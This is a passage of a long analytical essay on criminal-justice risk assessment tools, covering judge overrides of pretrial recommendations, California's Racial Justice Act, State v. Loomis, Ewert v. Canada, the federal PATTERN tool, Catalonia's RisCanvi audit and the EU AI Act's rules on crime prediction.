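New York City offers a much larger view of daily practice. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. Like the state's bail law, the city's tool is concerned with whether people will return to court. It recommended unconditional release for 88 percent of defendants, and judges' response depended heavily on the charge:

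| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges granted release when recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% |

The tool recommended release for 87 percent of Black defendants and 85 percent of White defendants. But among defendants charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release, judges granted release to 26 percent of Black defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of White defendants. Adjusting for other recorded factors, such as criminal history, reduced the gap between Black and White defendants from 17 percentage points to 9.

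Goh and colleagues attribute much of the gap to double counting. Judges were harsher toward people with earlier warrants, convictions or unstable housing, although the tool had already taken criminal history and housing into account. Double counting probably explains part of the gap. But a release recommendation covers a range of scores, and people with earlier warrants are likely to be nearer the cut-off, so some of the harshness may reflect real differences in risk. State law also requires judges to consider factors that the tool leaves out.

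How often judges followed release recommendations also varied by borough. For nonviolent felonies, they did so 72 percent of the time in the Bronx and 39 to 43 percent of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Two people with the same charge and recommendation could therefore have very different chances of release in different boroughs.

Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether judges considered the recommendations, which is a serious limitation. The judge in Dane County agreed with the PSA in 70 percent of cases without seeing it, so the high agreement on New York misdemeanors may only mean that judges would have released those people anyway.

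Individual judges also differ widely in how often they follow release recommendations. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 percent of judges followed them less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. A judge's age, previous job and area predicted some of this variation, but half of it remained unexplained.

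Judges who most often followed the tool's recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them least. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate, and racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the judges who followed the tool least could release more people without endangering the public. This is a reasonable inference, though it is weaker if those judges work in places with more dangerous defendants.

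Sentencing in Virginia shows a similar pattern of selective overrides. In a 2024 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined the state's tool for diverting low-risk offenders from prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations, favoring some offenders according to age, marital status and employment, and giving Black offenders longer sentences than the recommendations implied.

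A judge who departs from a forecast because of an offender's age may be considering how blameworthy the offender is, not misjudging the risk. The leniency toward people with jobs suggests that if a state removes employment from its tool, as the federal parole authorities did, judges may bring it back into their decisions. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges always following the tool, fewer people went to prison and sentences were shorter, but reoffending rose slightly. Their estimate is tentative because it assumes that imprisoned offenders, if released, would have behaved like released offenders with the same score.

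### When an override is an improvement

A judge who overrides a risk assessment tool can correct for an important fact the tool lacks. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) tested whether overrides do this by studying the decisions of 62 bail judges who received cases at random. Some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary.

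To find out why, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang searched case reports for facts the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses did not predict misconduct particularly well. The successful judges seem to have relied on more useful facts.

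This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants like cases treated alike. Banning overrides would give a defendant with a serious aggravating circumstance the same decision as one without it, while allowing overrides would make a defendant's freedom depend partly on how well the judge uses extra information. A county could instead identify the facts that the better judges use and record them for every defendant. The study covers only 62 judges, though, so it can suggest such facts but can't establish which belong in a tool.

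### Effects that fade

Judges may respond to a new tool only briefly. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compared defendants just before and just after a large Texas county introduced risk scores overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent and bonds that required no money rose by 6.5 percent, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, though there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

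Kentucky's reform lasted longer, but The Intercept reports that more than half of its initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Nobody there supervised how judges used the scores or penalized judges for ignoring them. In Virginia, the tool's influence also declined over time. New York had no new tool in these years, but judges in Queens followed 27 percent of release recommendations in violent felony cases in 2023, down from 38 percent in 2021.

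When a tool's influence on judges fades, two people with the same score and record may get different decisions because one was arrested in the month after the tool was introduced and the other a year later. Differences between courts may also grow if judges lose interest in the tool at different rates.

### Discretion before the judge decides

A score can move discretion to officials who act earlier in the case. Prosecutors choose the charge, and in New York judges followed 83 percent of release recommendations for misdemeanors but 30 percent for violent felonies. Suppose two men throw similar punches in similar fights, and one prosecutor charges a misdemeanor while another charges a violent felony. Even a perfectly consistent tool would not stop the different charges from affecting the bail decisions.

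Prosecutors also recommend bail. In a 1975 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, judges claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. Goh and colleagues suggest that prosecutors' policies may explain some of the differences between boroughs, but they can't tell from their data how much.

The people who complete the form also have discretion. In New York, staff of a separate agency interview defendants in holding cells and ask where they live. If a defendant sleeps on a cousin's sofa, one interviewer might record it as a current address and another might record no address, which could give the same person two different scores. In some places, pretrial officers can also override the tool's recommendation, out of public view.

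Utah avoided the interview problem by calculating the PSA automatically from court and police records. But its software could not read some records from other states, so defendants with those records got no score. The studies of judges' decisions do not measure how much discretion moves to other officials in these ways, so even if judges clearly differed less from one another, that would not prove that similar defendants fared more alike overall.

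### What the research supports

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had, at most, modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a 2019 review of 22 observational studies in which tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 percent and the odds of reoffending by 15 percent. A 37 percent reduction in odds would lower an incarceration rate from 40 to about 30 percent, which is more than a modest effect. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the estimate deserves little confidence compared with the null results from Dane County.

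A 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that tools widened racial disparities, but it also found few good studies. Albright's results show how a study could miss a widening disparity. Even if a tool makes similar recommendations for both races and each judge treats the races equally, the statewide gap can grow because some judges follow the tool and others don't.

The evidence suggests that judges do not follow scores blindly. They override them often, and participants in one laboratory experiment changed their predictions only 7 percent of the time after seeing an algorithm's advice. But the freedom to override scores also limits how much a tool can make decisions more consistent. In an earlier brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) warned that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Simulations of New York bail decisions showed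 large gains from replacing judges with an algorithm, but achieving those gains would require every judge to follow it, and no field study has observed anything close to that.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether a score reduces unlike treatment, researchers would have to measure how often two judges decide the same case differently. This is practical in Utah, where judges decide from a file without seeing the defendant. Researchers could send each file to two randomly chosen judges, who would decide separately, and then flip a coin to choose which decision took effect. Neither judge would know in advance whose decision would be chosen, so both would have reason to take the case seriously and to worry about blame.

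The researchers would randomly divide the judges into three groups. One would see no score, one a score alone, and one a score with a recommendation. They should randomize judges rather than cases, because a judge who saw the PSA in half the cases could learn its simple point system and apply it to the rest. Both judges assigned to a file would come from the same group. If judges without scores disagreed on 30 percent of files and judges with scores disagreed on 20 percent, the score would have made the treatment of identical cases more alike.

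The trial would need dozens of judges in each group, since a few unusual ones could otherwise produce a difference. Measuring disagreement for several months before anyone saw a score would also help. Judges can agree by jailing everyone, so the researchers would have to track release, rearrest and racial gaps as well. The trial should run for at least two years because the effect disappeared so quickly in Texas. The researchers would have to introduce the tool in randomly chosen counties to detect changes in how prosecutors charge people.

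Researchers could partly answer this question sooner with Utah's existing data. The PSA was available for a random half of defendants, and researchers have the files that judges saw. They could check whether judges' release rates for similar files were closer together when the judges had the PSA.

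## Who decides which features count

Judges and officials work under rules, written by others, about which facts may distinguish one offender from another. Legislatures wrote some of these rules in broad terms and left courts to interpret them. Agencies set many others when they built or bought a risk assessment tool, often with little public debate until someone sued, audited the tool or campaigned against it.

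### Similar records and similar conduct

Congress set the federal standard in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. It told the new U.S. Sentencing Commission to avoid unwarranted disparities among defendants with "similar records" who had been found guilty of "similar criminal conduct". The Commission has described this as the law's primary goal. The Act also requires judges to consider the need to avoid such disparities in every sentence they impose.

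Congress also required the commission's guidelines to be neutral as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status, and to treat education, work history and family ties as generally unacceptable reasons for recommending prison. By contrast, the federal parole table of the 1970s gave shorter terms to prisoners with a diploma, a job or a family to go home to.

Courts still had to decide whom to compare. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2018) reads the provision as promoting uniformity across the country, not among people convicted together. If the two burglars who planned a break-in together had been in federal court, neither could have relied on it just because the other got a shorter sentence. A complaint about disparity also assumes that "apples are being compared to apples", according to an Eleventh Circuit decision republished by FindLaw. For example, courts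 often reject comparisons with an accomplice who pleaded guilty or helped the prosecution.

The federal standard compares criminal records without accounting for differences in policing. The hypothetical Adam and Ben offended equally often, but Adam had one prior arrest and Ben had three because police watched Ben's district more closely. If every arrest had led to a conviction, the two men would not have "similar records", and a judge would have no reason under this provision to sentence them alike.

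California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 allows a different answer. Under the current text, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1071* (2025), people are similarly situated when the factors relevant to charging and sentencing are similar, even if not identical. Conviction history may be one of those factors. But if the defense produces evidence that racial profiling or biased policing may have affected that history, the court must consider the evidence. If Ben were Black and Adam White, Ben could argue that his two extra convictions should not prevent the two men from being considered similarly situated. The law does not specify how much a judge should then discount those convictions.

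The act covers charges, convictions and sentences rather than risk scores as such. Its definition still matters to the debate over risk assessment because most tools depend heavily on records of these.

### California's definition in court

California's legislature was responding to *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). A study of Georgia death sentences had found that people accused of killing White victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as people accused of killing Black victims, after accounting for hundreds of other factors. The US Supreme Court upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence anyway, because he had not proved that anyone in his case discriminated on purpose. A defendant in California no longer needs to prove intent, and statistics can be enough.

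A defendant who challenges a charge must show that prosecutors charged him more harshly than similarly situated people of other races who did similar things, and that they did this more often to people of his race in that county. Prosecutors can respond with race-neutral reasons, but a reason does not qualify if systemic bias influenced it.

The result can depend entirely on which defendants the court compares. Suppose a county's prosecutors handled 200 gang murders and added a charge that carries a harsher sentence in some of them:

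| Harsher charge added | Black defendants | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|
| With a prior violent conviction | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Without one | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| All | 56 of 100 (56%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

There is a gap of 18 percentage points if all gang murders are treated as comparable, but none if only people with similar records are compared. Under the federal standard, the second comparison would normally settle the matter. In California, the defense could reply that police produced some of the extra convictions by targeting Black neighborhoods, although this argument is weaker for violent crimes than for drug possession.

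In *California Racial Justice Act of 2020*, a guide for judges, the retired judge Couzens (2024) expects courts to compare criminal records and the circumstances of the crime, such as weapons, injuries and the number of victims. Couzens borrows a principle from equal protection law, that people need to be alike only for the purposes of the law in question. This is the same dependence on an outside rule that Westen pointed out.

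Judges have used both broad and narrow comparisons. In *People v. Windom*, a murder case in Contra Costa County, the comparison group was everyone prosecutors could have charged with a gang-related murder. The judge found in 2023 that prosecutors had sought the most serious version of the charge more often against Black defendants and had no race-neutral explanation. In *Mosby v. Superior Court* (2024), a defendant facing the death penalty named people of other races who had committed similar murders and had not faced it. Some had prior records or had killed more than one person. An appeals court held that these examples, together with county statistics, entitled him to a hearing. In *People v. Robinson* (2025), the California Court of Appeal rejected a man's challenge to human trafficking charges because he had not shown that he was similarly situated to the people he named.

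Few claims get as far as *Windom*. In the Assembly Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1958* (2026), the bill's author says that courts had decided only four disparity claims in more than five years and had found a violation in one. One reason is that defendants struggle to get the data. Chien and colleagues, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, built a database to help, with controls for criminal history and geography. But controlling for criminal history removes any disparity that biased policing created through the records, which is a drawback under this law.

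AB 1958 would have let defendants challenging their sentences compare themselves with people who had done similar things, instead of only with people convicted of the same offense. At present, a man convicted of a felony for a punch can't challenge his sentence by pointing to a lighter sentence for a similar punch charged as a misdemeanor. He would have to challenge the charge. The Assembly voted 33 to 22 for the bill on May 28, 2026, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *AB 1958* (2026). The bill needed 41 votes to pass.

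Four days later, the California Supreme Court issued its first four rulings on the act. It overturned the death sentence of a Black man whom a prosecutor had compared to a Bengal tiger. But two justices argued that the court had otherwise narrowed the law, partly by leaving some harmless violations without a remedy, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *California's Racial Justice Act Goes to Court* (2026). The Daily Journal's *Justices clarify and narrow path for Racial Justice Act claims* (2026) reports that the sharpest disagreements were about harmless error and coded language. Trial judges therefore still largely decide who counts as similarly situated.

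### Secrecy, group data and gender in *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, which cover misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violence.

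The judge received these scores in a report warning that they should not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's past failures on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis received six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, and he appealed on three grounds.

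Loomis argued first that he could not check whether the scores were accurate, because Northpointe kept the formula secret. The justices replied that he could check the inputs, including 21 answers about his record, and could offer other evidence that the scores were wrong. This answers only part of his objection, because he could correct a false entry of 12 prior arrests but could not argue that the formula gave prior arrests too much weight. The forger in the federal parole example could have made that argument, because the parole board had published its point system.

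His second argument was that the scores described a group and that he had a right to an individual sentence. Wisconsin's own corrections department gave him some support, warning in its guidance that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even without having committed a violent offense. The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases. The justices agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise constitutional problems. But they thought that considering the score alongside other facts made a sentence more individual, since the judge would know more. Their reasoning is close to Lippert-Rasmussen's view of individual treatment.

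The third argument was about gender, and the secrecy weakened it. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS scored men and women in the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. These two methods can have opposite effects. If a set of answers puts someone above 75 of 100 women but only 55 of 100 men, ranking by sex would give a woman with those answers an 8 out of 10 and a man a 6, which would favor the man.

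The justices did not settle which account was right. They held that using gender made the tool more accurate, which benefited defendants too, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his gender. The accuracy argument works for the method Loomis described, since men reoffend more often, but it is weaker for the method the state described. If women and men with the same rank reoffend at different rates, a judge who reads their ranks the same way will misjudge one group. Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren*, the beer case, but he had not made an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide one.

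The court upheld the sentence unanimously and set limits on future use. Judges may consider a COMPAS score when they divert low-risk people from prison, set the conditions of supervision or assess whether someone can live safely in the community. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must also warn that:

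- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, Wisconsin has not yet validated it on its own population, and it needs constant monitoring
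- its developers designed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing

The limits are hard to apply. For someone like Loomis, deciding that community supervision would be unsafe largely amounts to deciding on prison. The court accepted the judge's use of the score mainly because he later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, which any judge can say. The warnings also list possible faults without estimating their size, so a judge who takes them seriously still can't tell whether to discount a score slightly or ignore it.

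Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the court had not understood COMPAS and, since it "needed all the help it could get", should have accepted a brief from Northpointe.

Loomis thought judges should compare defendants by their own conduct and character, while the state defended comparing them by statistical risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed both and let the sentencing judge decide how much weight to give each. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

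### Tools tested on other people in *Ewert v. Canada*

Wisconsin's missing validation study was one item in a list of warnings, but a similar gap decided a case in Canada. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violence or sexual offending. He argued that researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The results could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole.

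The prison service scored everyone by the same rules, so it could claim consistency. Ewert argued that the same answers might not mean the same thing for people from different cultures. His complaint was therefore about reliability, and it resembles the case of the older women with a pending charge, whose risk a formula might misstate every time.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert by seven votes to two. A federal statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. The majority held that this duty covers test results. It found that the service had breached the duty by using the tools for years after learning of the concern, without checking whether the concern was justified. The majority also rejected the assumption that treating all offenders the same is always fair. The two dissenting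 justices thought the duty covered facts in a prisoner's file, such as names and dates, but not the validity of psychological tests.

The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, including discrimination, partly because the evidence did not show that the tools overstated his risk. It declared that the service had broken the law but did not ban the tools, which left the service to do the research and decide what should replace them. Canada's auditor general reported in 2022 that the service still placed Indigenous and Black prisoners in maximum security disproportionately often. Those placements depend partly on a scale that was not among the five tools Ewert challenged, so they are not a direct test of how well the service complied.

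The ruling sensibly puts the burden on the prison service, which has the files of thousands of people, rather than on a prisoner, who can't run a validation study. *Loomis* left each defendant to argue about the same gap.

*Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* tested a widely used tool, originally from Canada, on 131,899 assessments from 2012 to 2022 and found that its predictions in Minnesota were only weak to moderate.

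### PATTERN in federal prisons

Congress chose risk level as a basis for comparing federal prisoners. The First Step Act of 2018 ordered the Justice Department to build a tool that sorts them into four levels, and the department introduced PATTERN in 2019. Prisoners earn time credits by completing programs. Those at the minimum or low level can generally use the credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement sooner, or to begin supervised release up to a year early. Those at the medium or high level usually need a warden's approval to use their credits.

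The law requires the department to review the tool every year, compare reoffending among "similarly classified prisoners" of different demographic groups, and reduce any unwarranted differences as far as possible. It does not require equal false positive rates. Its standard is close to the one Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, under which people with the same risk level should reoffend at similar rates regardless of their demographic group.

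PATTERN does not use race, and it has separate scales for men and women. Critics of the first version objected to two of its predictors. One was age at first arrest or conviction, which depends on local policing as well as behavior. The other was whether the person had been allowed to report to prison voluntarily, which may depend on wealth and a good lawyer. The Justice Department dropped both in January 2020 and gave more weight to conduct in prison, which prisoners can change.

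Removing those predictors did not make the forecasts equally accurate. The department's 2021 review found that the general scales predicted too much reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to White prisoners, but some of the violence scales predicted too little for certain minority groups. A single correction in favor of minority prisoners would therefore have made some forecasts worse. The review also led to a new version of the tool, after researchers found mistakes in earlier scoring.

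The over-prediction can directly harm prisoners. If a Black prisoner and a White prisoner are equally likely to reoffend but the tool rates the first as medium risk and the second as low risk, only the second can use his credits without special permission. The tool treats them differently even though they are alike by the standard Congress chose. "Reoffending" here mostly means being arrested or returning to prison within three years, so a tool could also pass the annual review while reproducing differences in policing. The Justice Department makes the final decision on revisions, though it has to publish the reviews.

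### The pretrial reversals of 2020

Before 2020, many opponents of money bail wanted to replace it with risk assessment. Under money bail, a person who can pay can go free while someone with the same charge and the same chance of returning to court stays in jail because they can't. Releasing people according to risk would treat the two alike. On this basis, California passed a law in 2018 that would have abolished money bail and required courts to use risk assessments to help decide whom to hold.

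The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had promoted risk assessment tools for years, withdrew its support in February 2020. It concluded that the tools relied on data shaped by racial inequality in policing and courts, and could no longer be part of a fair pretrial system. The institute now doubted that people with the same score were really alike, though its view of money bail had not changed.

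The bail industry collected enough signatures to put California's law to a popular vote as Proposition 25. The industry had a financial interest in defeating the law. Human Rights Watch and the state branch of the NAACP, which had no such interest, also opposed it, partly because they expected the tools to discriminate against poor people and minorities. In November 2020, about 56 percent of voters rejected the law.

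It is hard to tell from the result what voters thought of algorithms, because a "no" vote could express support for money bail, distrust of formulas or fear of releasing dangerous people. The vote kept money bail, so two otherwise similar defendants could still be treated differently because of their wealth. It also did not ban risk assessment, so counties that already used a tool could continue. The following year, California's Supreme Court held in *In re Humphrey* that courts can't jail people solely because they are too poor to pay bail.

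### The audit of RisCanvi

RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, has caused much less public conflict. Of its 43 predictors, 20 are fixed, such as age at first offense, and 23 can change, such as education. Staff use the result to advise judges on parole, decide how restrictive a sentence should be, and plan rehabilitation. The law requires an assessment before anyone leaves prison.

A 2024 external audit by the data science company Dribia found that the tool missed many reoffenders and that its false positive rates differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners, Singh and Castillo report. Comparing those rates follows ProPublica's idea of fairness, with nationality in place of race. The prisons' approach fits a different idea of fairness, because a national and a foreigner with the same 43 answers get the same score.

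Singh and Castillo add criticisms that would matter under either view. The tool was trained on only about a thousand releases, while their own dataset has about 17 times as many. Staff are supposed to reassess prisoners every six months, but most records show longer gaps. A prisoner who has finished a course since his last assessment may therefore look riskier than one who finished the same course before being assessed.

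RisCanvi forecasts returns to prison instead of arrests, which is a more careful outcome than most American tools use. But courts are slow, so some people return for crimes they committed before their first term, and officials have to work out which returns count. They don't do this regularly, so the training data are often out of date. A county that used arrests would have more current data, but arrests are a worse outcome to forecast. For now, prison staff and judges can depart from the score, and the Catalan authorities decide whether to change it, though European law may soon limit that choice.

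### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some AI systems that forecast crime and regulates others. It bans those that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. According to the preamble, people should be judged on what they have actually done, not solely on characteristics such as nationality, birthplace, address, number of children, debt or type of car. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective facts already link the person to it.

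Other AI systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending are "high-risk" if law enforcement authorities, including bodies that carry out criminal sentences, use them. These systems are legal, but their developers must meet standards for data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Developers must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later versions. Singh and Castillo place recidivism tools in this class and argue that training on rearrests can create such a loop.

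The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". A tool that forecast crime from a person's address and debts alone would be illegal, but one that also used a criminal record would probably be classed as high-risk instead. The act has no general rule about how much weight the address could then have, while critics who base punishment on desert would object to giving it any. The act also applies only to AI systems, which it defines partly by their ability to infer outputs from inputs. It is doubtful that this definition covers a short list of points that a clerk adds up by hand.

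The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The original text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. Legislators have thus decided that the state can't treat someone as a likely criminal because of personal characteristics alone, but regulators and courts will have to decide what a person's record must add to allow such a prediction.

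### American guidance in 2026

The United States has no comparable federal law, and the newest national guidance is voluntary. *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, published in March 2026 by a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan think tank, takes agencies through five phases: preparing, classifying the system, buying it, introducing it and reassessing it. It includes a procedure for prohibited systems and separate advice on tools already in use. The advice on existing tools matters most for risk assessment because many agencies chose their tools years ago.

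In September, the council applied the framework to three hypothetical cases. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) lists one on AI tools that classify people in state prisons, alongside cases on police reports and public defenders. The case studies do not approve or reject any product. They reflect the view that the same technology can raise different questions depending on its purpose, the people it affects, its data and how well an agency can oversee it. On this view, a predictor might be acceptable for assigning job training but not for assigning someone to maximum security.

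The framework is flexible enough that two states could follow every step and still disagree about whether prisoners with different work histories are alike. The agency that buys the tool would make that decision, and a prisoner would have no right under the framework to challenge it. Agencies may not be well prepared to make it. In *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, a RAND report for the council, Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) find limited shared understanding of how the various AI tools in the justice system work. Justice Abrahamson had made the same complaint about her own court ten years earlier.
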